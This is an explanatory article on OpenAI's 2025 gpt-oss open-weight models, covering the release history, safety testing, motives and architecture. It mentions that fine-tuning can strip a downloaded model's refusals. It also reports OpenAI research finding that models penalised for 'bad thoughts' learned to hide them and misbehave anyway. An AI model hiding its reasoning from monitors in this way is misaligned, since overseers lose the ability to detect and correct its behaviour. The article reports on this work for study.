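# OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025

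## What are open weights, and what had OpenAI released before 2025?

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that the American company OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Anyone may download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on a computer of their own. OpenAI, best known for ChatGPT, had not offered a language model on those terms since GPT-2 in 2019. In between it sold access to its language models and kept the weights to itself, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba gave away models that outscored American rivals on some reasoning tests. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, set the release against that competition and against an admission by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Because nobody can recall a downloaded model,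 OpenAI also retrained the larger one as an attacker might before letting it out, and published the results.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It does this through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers it uses in them. Researchers also call the weights parameters and use their count as a rough measure of a model's size. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

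These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The model predicts the next word in a passage of real text, and a program measures how far off the prediction was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluently and has absorbed much of what the text contains. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

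The finished weights are an ordinary computer file. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model or train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually takes far less data and computing power than the original run because the model has already learned the language. OpenAI gave a harmless example in 2019, when it described a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write a review for a chosen star rating and product category. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the file can remove those refusals through fine-tuning because they are stored in the weights too.

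Unlike GPT-2, the gpt-oss models are reasoning models, which means they work through a problem in writing before they answer. In this chain of thought, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Longer chains of thought generally give more accurate answers but take more time and computing.

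### Hosted access and downloaded weights

Most people use language models that run on the maker's servers. They send a request and get back only the answer. Software developers do the same through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The weights never leave the company, so it can watch for abuse, block certain requests, close accounts, or quickly replace the model with a corrected version.

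OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was collecting views on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had found hackers working for several states who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

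The developer loses all of these controls once people download the weights. It can publish an improved version, but the old copies still work. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, or train them directly for harm, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

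Open weights are appealing because of the same loss of control. An organisation with confidential records can run the model on its own premises and send nothing outside. Academics can study the model's internal workings, which an API mostly hides, and developers can adapt it to uses that its maker never considered. OpenAI listed much the same benefits in its 2024 comment, and concluded that the United States would do best with both kinds of release. However, "open-weight" means only that the weights are available. The developer may keep the training data and training code secret, and people disagree about whether such a model should be called "open source".

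### GPT-2 and the turn to closed models

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version of the model. It said people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to allow time to discuss the consequences before many people had such a model.

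In May OpenAI turned the experiment into what it called a staged release, putting out larger versions at intervals. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, explains that the gaps between releases leave time to analyse risks and benefits. The February version had 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full model's size. OpenAI followed it with a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August, then released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

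Researchers gathered evidence in the intervals between releases. A Cornell University team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that this small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss six years later, retraining the model for harmful purposes to see what it could then do.

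OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was limited support, because the company made the statement on the day it published the full model, when the public record covered only the smaller versions. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the full model had a limited effect. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

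OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable successor. Instead, it opened an API on 11 June 2020, starting with a free two-month trial for invited users before paid access began, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the change. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations outside big companies could have used the weights. An API also seemed safer because nobody could predict how people would use the technology, and OpenAI could restrict access later. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. Because commercial interest and caution both favoured an API, the decision does not show which mattered more to OpenAI.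 From then on, OpenAI also offered its flagship models without publishing their weights.

After GPT-2, OpenAI still published the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Neither is a general-purpose language model of the GPT kind, so *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) claims only that the gpt-oss models are the company's first open-weight *language* models since GPT-2. Goldman's claim that OpenAI had released no open-weight model of any kind since GPT-2 is too broad, and her article also misdates GPT-2 to 2020. The full GPT-2 was released five years and nine months before gpt-oss.

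### The Preparedness Framework

In 2019 OpenAI had worried about spam and fake news, but by 2025 its formal test for releasing a model concerned much larger disasters. The company's policy for tracking them is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Version 2, from April 2025, was in force when gpt-oss came out. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

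OpenAI watches three areas of ability most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fails these criteria, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in version 2. The framework therefore no longer covers disinformation, the risk that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2. OpenAI deals with disinformation partly by investigating misuse of its own products, but this doesn't help when someone runs a copy of a model on their own computer.

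The level that matters most for gpt-oss is High capability. A model reaches it when it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI spells out what that means in each category:

- In biology and chemistry, the model gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.
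- In cybersecurity, the model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It might automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice.
- In AI self-improvement, the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

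Critical is the level above High, for models that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

The tests are supposed to approximate the most that an adversary could get out of a model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses. For models whose weights OpenAI intends to publish, the framework lists fine-tuning as an example of what testing should include. This is sensible because the usual safeguards do little for an open-weight model. OpenAI's main examples of protection against malicious users are refusals that withstand trickery, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted people. Fine-tuning can remove the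 refusals, nobody monitors a private computer, and anyone can download the weights. A High model with open weights would therefore have almost no safeguards left to meet the requirement. In 2024 OpenAI had suggested that reducing the risks of such a model might require outside measures, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders. So in practice, the case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model staying below High even after an attacker had modified it.

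OpenAI's hosted models have since exceeded that level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported the company's first Critical rating for a model, also in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite.

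### Absolute and marginal risk

We can judge the danger of a release by its absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm that a model could enable, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the harm that the release adds to what existing models and tools already enable. Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computers, and two models that are already free to download can do it equally well. The absolute risk is serious because people could use the new model to attack hospitals, but the marginal risk is small because anyone who wanted such help could already get it.

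OpenAI made both kinds of argument as early as May 2019, when it defended releasing the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its argument about absolute risk was that this version had substantially lower potential for misuse than the full model. It also argued from marginal risk, saying that many others could already train something similar.

High capability is closer to an absolute standard. The biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release of a dangerous model in 2025 does not make it easier to stay under the threshold. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked both an absolute and a marginal question: whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It answered no to both. In the model card, OpenAI did not ask whether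 the release would significantly advance what open models can do in cybersecurity.

The framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly says it is doing so, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. If each developer considered only the risk its release added to the previous one, a series of small increases could lead to a model that none of them would have released at the start.

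## Why did OpenAI decide to release open weights again, and why was the release delayed twice?

On 31 January 2025, six of OpenAI's leaders took questions on Reddit. One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" Altman replied that the company was discussing it, that he thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that this was not the company's highest priority (Sherrer, 2025, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*). Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said OpenAI was considering more releases but had made no final decision.

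The session took place days after DeepSeek's app had displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the United States. The excitement around the app was about R1, a reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek had published. Another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans. He called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would build better ones but keep less of a lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). He also credited R1 with OpenAI's plan to show users more of its models' reasoning, but his answer about weights did not mention DeepSeek. The evidence that DeepSeek influenced his position on open weights is therefore the timing and his remark about the shrinking lead.

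### The March announcement

Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities in the coming months. He wrote that the company had thought about it for a long time while other priorities came first, but that "now it feels important to do" (Crouse, 2025, *Developers Wanted*). He did not say what had changed since January.

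The same day, OpenAI put a feedback form on its website asking developers which open models they had used, what they wanted from one made by OpenAI, and what they would do with it. It also planned meetings, first in San Francisco and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, where developers could give their views and later try early prototypes. Altman said OpenAI still had some decisions to make (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*). In the model card, OpenAI later credited feedback from the open-source community in general terms, so it is hard to tell how much the meetings changed.

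In the March post, Altman also promised that OpenAI would test the model under its Preparedness Framework, as it would any other, and would do extra work because people would modify this one after release. OpenAI had therefore committed to some testing of modified versions more than three months before it cited safety as a reason for delay.

### The June postponement

OpenAI originally planned to publish the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. Around 10 June, Altman announced a delay until later in the summer, without mentioning safety. He wrote that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", which would be worth the wait but needed more time.

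BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted a month later that Altman had still not explained what the team had done. Nothing in the finished models obviously matches the discovery. Goldman reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote shortly before the launch that OpenAI had built them only from publicly known architectural components. The discovery could still have concerned the training data or the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes only in outline. It could also have been ordinary progress described in marketing terms, and BGR advised its readers not to get too excited.

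Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) suggested a less flattering reason, that OpenAI might need more time to match expectations when Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were all offering open-weight models. The article cited no source inside the company. Its guess is reasonable for any firm entering a crowded market late, but no evidence specific to the June delay supports it.

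### The July postponement

By 10 July, The Verge had reported that OpenAI would publish the model the following week on Microsoft's Azure and other cloud platforms. On Friday 11 July, US time, Altman confirmed that plan but postponed the launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not yet know how long that would take. He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and that this was new for the company.

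Aidan Clark, who led the open-weight project, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." Deprecating software means telling users to stop relying on it, usually before withdrawing it, and OpenAI can withdraw only the models it hosts.

Clark's argument applies to quality as well as misuse, since a clumsy or unreliable model would also stay in circulation under OpenAI's name. He called the model "phenomenal", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The French news site ActuIA reported that he also said the bar for an open model was high and the team wanted more time to be sure it was proud of the release. The delay may therefore also have involved work other than the safety tests that Altman mentioned.

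Altman did not name the high-risk areas, but biology is the most likely one, because OpenAI was already worried about it in its other products. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in June that he expected some successors of o3, then a leading OpenAI reasoning model, to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July, six days after the postponement, OpenAI published its safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it chose to treat as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI could not apply a hosted product's safeguards to downloaded weights, so it had good reason to make sure that nobody could easily push gpt-oss to the same level. This makes Altman's explanation credible, although it does not prove that safety was the only reason.

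### Did Kimi K2 cause the delay?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of a large model called Kimi K2 in the same week that Altman announced the July postponement. The timing suggests another possible explanation, which is that OpenAI did not want to launch beside a free model that might outperform its own and may have cited safety as a more respectable reason to wait.

Some press coverage at the time linked the delay to competition from other open models. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the postponement as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep pace with Chinese open models. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which disclosed that its owner, Alibaba, makes such models. ActuIA suggested that the extra time could help OpenAI position its model against rivals such as those of Mistral and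 DeepSeek. Neither offered evidence from inside OpenAI. At the launch briefing in August, OpenAI also declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models on general benchmarks. It may have been nervous about the comparison, or it may just as easily have preferred to compare its models with each other.

The safety study contains better evidence, which counts against the idea that OpenAI used the delay to catch up. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, finished testing gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out. It also reports that all the study's evaluations used a near-final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) with abilities similar to those of the released version. So the model was almost complete before Kimi K2 appeared, and OpenAI did not make it much more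 capable afterwards.

On present evidence, the safety explanation is better supported, because OpenAI gave it at the time and had a pressing concern about biological risks. OpenAI could still have postponed the launch because of publicity, which would not have required changing the model, but no published document or named insider connects Kimi K2 with the decision.

Kimi K2 did change how OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI had at first planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1, but it added Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking after they came out partway through. Having a strong rival in the comparison made the release easier to defend, even though that rival may have made the launch less impressive.

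### What OpenAI did between 11 July and 5 August

Neither the model card nor the safety study contains a dated log of OpenAI's work during the delay, but a few details allow a partial reconstruction.

The comparison with Kimi K2 is the clearest case, because OpenAI could not test that model's weights until Moonshot published them. It must therefore have run these tests at about the time of the postponement or later. The safety study's bibliography also gives 1 August as the date the team consulted Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the team was still working on the paper four days before the launch.

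The timing of other work is less clear. OpenAI asked outside experts, including the independent evaluation group METR, to review its method for retraining the model as an attacker might. METR (2025) says that OpenAI first shared a draft with results from a different model, o4-mini, and then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice. Reviewers could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Those changes would have fit into the 16 business days between the postponement and the launch, but METR gives no calendar dates, and the limit may have reflected the earlier July launch date instead.

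SecureBio's tests included a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already retrained for biology, so at least some of this retraining happened before Kimi K2's release and probably before Altman's post. After the reviewers' comments, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, introduced a new test of that skill and updated an old virology test. Any of these could be among the "additional safety tests" Altman mentioned, but OpenAI has not said which of them it did in July.

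### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI published both models on 5 August. Altman described them as the result of billions of dollars of research and said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible. Greg Brockman, the company's president, acknowledged that "it's been a long time" since the last open model and called the new ones complementary to OpenAI's other products.

The practical reason OpenAI gave most often was demand from people who wanted to run models themselves. In a statement from the time of the March announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said that start-ups and developers had asked to fine-tune models for special tasks, adjust how quickly they respond, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Altman also expected interest from governments and large companies, according to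 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first 'open-weights' model since 2019* (2025). Before the launch, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as hosting the models on-site and fine-tuning them on specialised data.

Outsiders confirmed the demand. In Goldman (2025), *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data and AI company Databricks, gave the examples of a financial firm that does not want customer data to leave its own systems and a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Databricks had an interest in the matter, since it later became one of OpenAI's launch partners. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, made a similar argument about OpenAI's existing customers. If they needed to run part of a project in their own data centre or on a small device,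 OpenAI had nothing to offer for that part, and they could use another company's open model instead. Google already covered both needs with its closed Gemini models and its smaller open Gemma models.

Demand is the best-documented motive, but it does not explain the timing. OpenAI described many of the same benefits in its 2024 comment to the US government but released no open-weight language model at the time.

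OpenAI's other main argument was political. Its launch-day essay, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), called AI models a form of soft power and said that the country with the most widely adopted models would set the standards for others. OpenAI hoped that free American models would persuade undecided countries to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It planned to offer gpt-oss through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping governments build AI infrastructure, and to organisations that its nonprofit supports. The essay also noted that some governments cannot send data abroad and so need a model they can run at home.

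OpenAI's policy newsletter, *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), repeated much of this and added an economic argument, citing a Harvard estimate that open-source software is worth nearly $9 trillion to its users. That figure covers all open-source software, most of which is unrelated to language models, so it provides little evidence about the value of open weights.

OpenAI had made a political case for open models months before the launch. In March it told the White House that the choice between open and closed was a false one, and on 31 March Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "U.S.-led democratic AI" needed a balance of both to prevail over Chinese AI. This argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statements. According to Goldman, one reason the company had given for not releasing open models was that Chinese firms would use them to improve their own.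 In January OpenAI had stressed the need to protect the most capable American models from competitors who might take the technology. Chinese developers can download gpt-oss as easily as anyone else. Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides".

The two positions are compatible if the open model is good enough to attract users but weaker than OpenAI's closed models. Lehane suggested something like this when he said that closed models protect America's strategic advantage. A weaker open model also suited OpenAI commercially. Rao observed in April that the company could not release an open model that competed with its paid ones, and predicted something "big, but not too big". The result was close to his prediction. OpenAI rated gpt-oss-120b near o4-mini, one of its smaller hosted models, and kept stronger models closed. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman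 that such a release gives developers something useful while limiting the loss of trade secrets and protecting the core business.

### Competition, US policy and the dispute with Musk

At the press briefing, OpenAI presented gpt-oss as an attempt to give users what they wanted. Goldman thought it was also clearly a response to competition from open models. Altman's comments in January make this plausible, and DeepSeek helps to explain the timing, which user demand does not. In the two months after DeepSeek's success, Altman went from calling open weights a lower priority to announcing a model. Rao, however, did not consider the plan a major reaction to DeepSeek, although he said the episode had shown that Chinese start-ups were no longer behind. He put more weight on influence among developers, which OpenAI risked losing if it stayed out of open models, and named Meta as the company it would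 have to challenge in the West. On the day of the announcement, Altman promised not to do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, a restriction in the licence of Meta's Llama models.

The idea of an open release predates DeepSeek. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, before Stability AI, a British company known for its open image generator, or someone else did. He wrote that the release would help discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced it.

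Altman's email is unusually good evidence of motive because he was writing privately to colleagues, and the motive it reveals is less generous than any OpenAI gave in public in 2025. It shows that he had considered giving away a model to hold back competitors, but not that he still thought this way three years later. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and by 2025 several well-funded companies had strong open models, so a release could deter less competition. It is safer to conclude that competition was part of OpenAI's thinking about open weights well before DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek made the question urgent.

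American policy is a weaker explanation. The White House's AI Action Plan cannot have caused the decision, because Altman announced the decision in March 2025 and the plan was not published until July. The plan encouraged open-weight models, and OpenAI wrote in its launch essay that gpt-oss was designed to "meet that moment". OpenAI had itself tried to influence the plan in March, through a submission to the White House that discussed open and closed models. The plan probably made the release more welcome in Washington and gave OpenAI some of the language for its essay.

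Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, may also have given the company a reason to look more open. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused it of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He testified at the 2026 trial that by late 2022 he had come to believe OpenAI's founders were "betraying their promise" (PBS). OpenAI was also under pressure to become a for-profit company. Singh reported in March 2025 that it had to do so by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment. A free model, offered partly through the nonprofit, could have helped OpenAI argue that it still served the public.

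Nobody has produced evidence that Musk's lawsuit influenced the decision. *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*, a post on the personal blog uzyn, called Altman's Reddit answer interesting in light of the lawsuit, but it pointed only to the coincidence. OpenAI's response to Musk also did not depend on releasing anything. The company published a 2016 email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI and that OpenAI did not need to share the science. OpenAI said Musk had accepted this.

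## What are gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and how capable were they?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are text-only models. Much of their design follows from the need to fit on hardware that companies could buy and run on their own premises. The larger model runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below o4-mini on most of OpenAI's mathematics, science and programming tests, but both models were unreliable on simple factual questions.

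### How a mixture-of-experts network works

Both models are transformers, the type of neural network used in GPT-2 and most language models since. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss) and passes the list through a stack of layers.

Each layer changes the numbers in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" can mean something different after "river" than after "savings". A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary, chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

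In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. gpt-oss instead uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only four of them for any one token. The name is a little misleading because nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and training determines what each one does.

A small component called the router makes the choice. It multiplies the token's list by a table of weights, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the four highest scores. It then turns those four into shares that add up to 1. If *s*ᵢ is the score of expert *i*, the formula is:

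share of expert *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(*s*) over the four chosen experts)

The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its share and adds up the results. If the four highest scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%, and the layer doesn't run the remaining experts for this token. Every layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to a different set of four.

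| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 4 | 4 |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Their number can be reconstructed from the breakdown in OpenAI's model card. The larger model's experts hold 114.71 billion parameters in total, or about 24.9 million each. For each token, the model uses four experts in each of its 36 layers, which makes 144 experts with about 3.6 billion parameters. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the final conversion into probabilities adds about 0.58 billion, for a total of 5.1 billion.

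By the same calculation, the two models' experts are the same size, but gpt-oss-120b has six times as many. It therefore has 5.6 times the parameters of gpt-oss-20b but uses only about 1.4 times as many for each token.

The models' design is unusually sparse. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis calculated in *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) that gpt-oss-120b uses 4.4% of its parameters at a time and gpt-oss-20b uses 17.2%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is about as big as gpt-oss-120b but has more than three times as many active parameters, at 17 billion. Using fewer parameters at a time makes a model faster and cheaper to run.

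### Why the larger model fits on one processor

The router may choose any expert for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory even though most are idle. A mixture of experts therefore reduces computation but not memory use. To save memory, OpenAI used quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor shared by each block of 32, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. The experts hold about 98% of the larger model's parameters, so compressing them alone makes the model much smaller.

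| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 114.71 billion | 4.25 | 60.9 GB |
| Everything else | 2.12 billion | 16 | 4.2 GB |
| Total | 116.83 billion | | 65.2 GB |

A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a gibibyte (GiB) is about 7% larger, so 65.2 GB is about 60.7 GiB. OpenAI lists the file at 60.8 GiB, and rounding probably accounts for most of the difference. If all its parameters were stored at 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 218 GiB and need at least three 80 GB processors. The same method gives 12.8 GiB for gpt-oss-20b, which matches OpenAI's listed size. At 16 bits, that model would take up about 39 GiB.

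Storing a model's numbers less precisely usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. OpenAI limited the loss by applying this compression during the later stages of training, so that training could adjust the models to the lower precision.

The processor also needs memory for the text it is working on. Both models can handle 131,072 tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 197 A4 pages. For each earlier token, the attention step stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which can take up more memory than the model itself in a long conversation.

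OpenAI reduced the memory needed for keys and values in two ways. Attention in gpt-oss has 64 parallel parts, called heads, which share eight sets of keys and values instead of having one each. Also, only every other layer uses the whole text, while the layers in between use just the last 128 tokens. With 16-bit storage, the keys and values for a full-length text take up about 4.5 GiB in gpt-oss-120b. Without these changes they would take up 72 GiB, and the model would not fit on one processor with a text of that length.

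gpt-oss-20b leaves less memory to spare than the larger model. OpenAI says it needs only 16 GB, but the weights and a text of the maximum length would together use nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for other programs. Shorter texts use less memory, and Artificial Analysis reported that recent MacBooks could run the model at dozens of tokens per second.

### How OpenAI trained the models, and what it kept back

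OpenAI trained both models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with a focus on science, technology, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It filtered out some hazardous material, especially about biology. The models' knowledge ends in June 2024, more than a year before their release.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to running a thousand of them for about three months. The smaller model took a little over a tenth of that. OpenAI gives these figures in its account of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they may exclude the reinforcement learning that came afterwards. They also don't cover earlier experiments, which presumably accounted for much of the "billions of dollars of research" that Altman said went into the models.

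After pre-training the models, OpenAI trained them further with a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini. It first trained them on example answers, then used reinforcement learning on problems in programming, mathematics, science and other subjects.

OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought directly. Its earlier research had found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" could teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway, and OpenAI wanted developers to be able to monitor the models' reasoning. As a result, the chain of thought may contain false or offensive statements, so OpenAI told developers not to show it to users unfiltered. In one of the company's examples, gpt-oss-120b is told not to use the number 5 in any form. It uses the number repeatedly in its chain of thought but avoids it in its answers.

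Along with the weights, OpenAI published the tool that splits text into tokens and sample code for running the models. It did not publish the training data or its exact size, the training code, or the details of the reinforcement learning. It also withheld the base models, which are the versions produced by pre-training, before further training to reason and follow instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce gpt-oss or check directly whether the training data included questions from the tests below.

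### Reasoning levels, tools and the harmony format

Users can set the models' reasoning level to low, medium or high with a short line in the instructions. A higher level produces a longer chain of thought.

Longer reasoning improves accuracy most in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 50.4% of the questions at the low reasoning level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without using any tools. gpt-oss-20b rose from 37.1% at low to 91.7% at high, nearly matching the larger model. It wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens per problem, or about 30 pages.

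Longer reasoning helps less when a question depends on knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the larger model's score rose only from 67.1% to 80.1%. The highest setting was occasionally worse than medium. On a test that simulates airline customer service, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

OpenAI also trained the models to use a web browser, run Python code and call functions that a developer has defined, such as one that looks up a customer's order. The model writes a request to use a tool, and other software must carry it out and return the result, which the model can use as it continues its chain of thought. OpenAI supplied basic versions of that software. In an OpenAI demonstration, gpt-oss-120b looked for leaked details of its own design and used the browser 28 times before it found an article that gave the number of experts.

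All of this depends on a layout for conversations that OpenAI calls the harmony format. Special markers show where each message starts and ends, who wrote it and who should see it. There are five roles, and if instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the highest rank:

1. system, for the most basic settings and rules
2. developer, for the instructions of whoever built the application
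3. user
4. assistant, which is the model itself
5. tool, for results that come back from a browser or other program

Each message the model writes goes into one of three channels. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, "commentary" is mainly for calls to developers' functions, and "final" holds the answer for the user. When a conversation continues, the software should delete the chains of thought from previous answers. OpenAI stressed that the models would perform worse without the correct format, and some early hosting services ran them incorrectly.

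### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three of its hosted reasoning models: o3-mini, the newer o4-mini, and o3, the largest of them. The table shows results at the high reasoning level. Scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating. An asterisk means the model had no tools on a test where the others did.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
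|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.9 | 86.5* | 99.5 | 98.4 |
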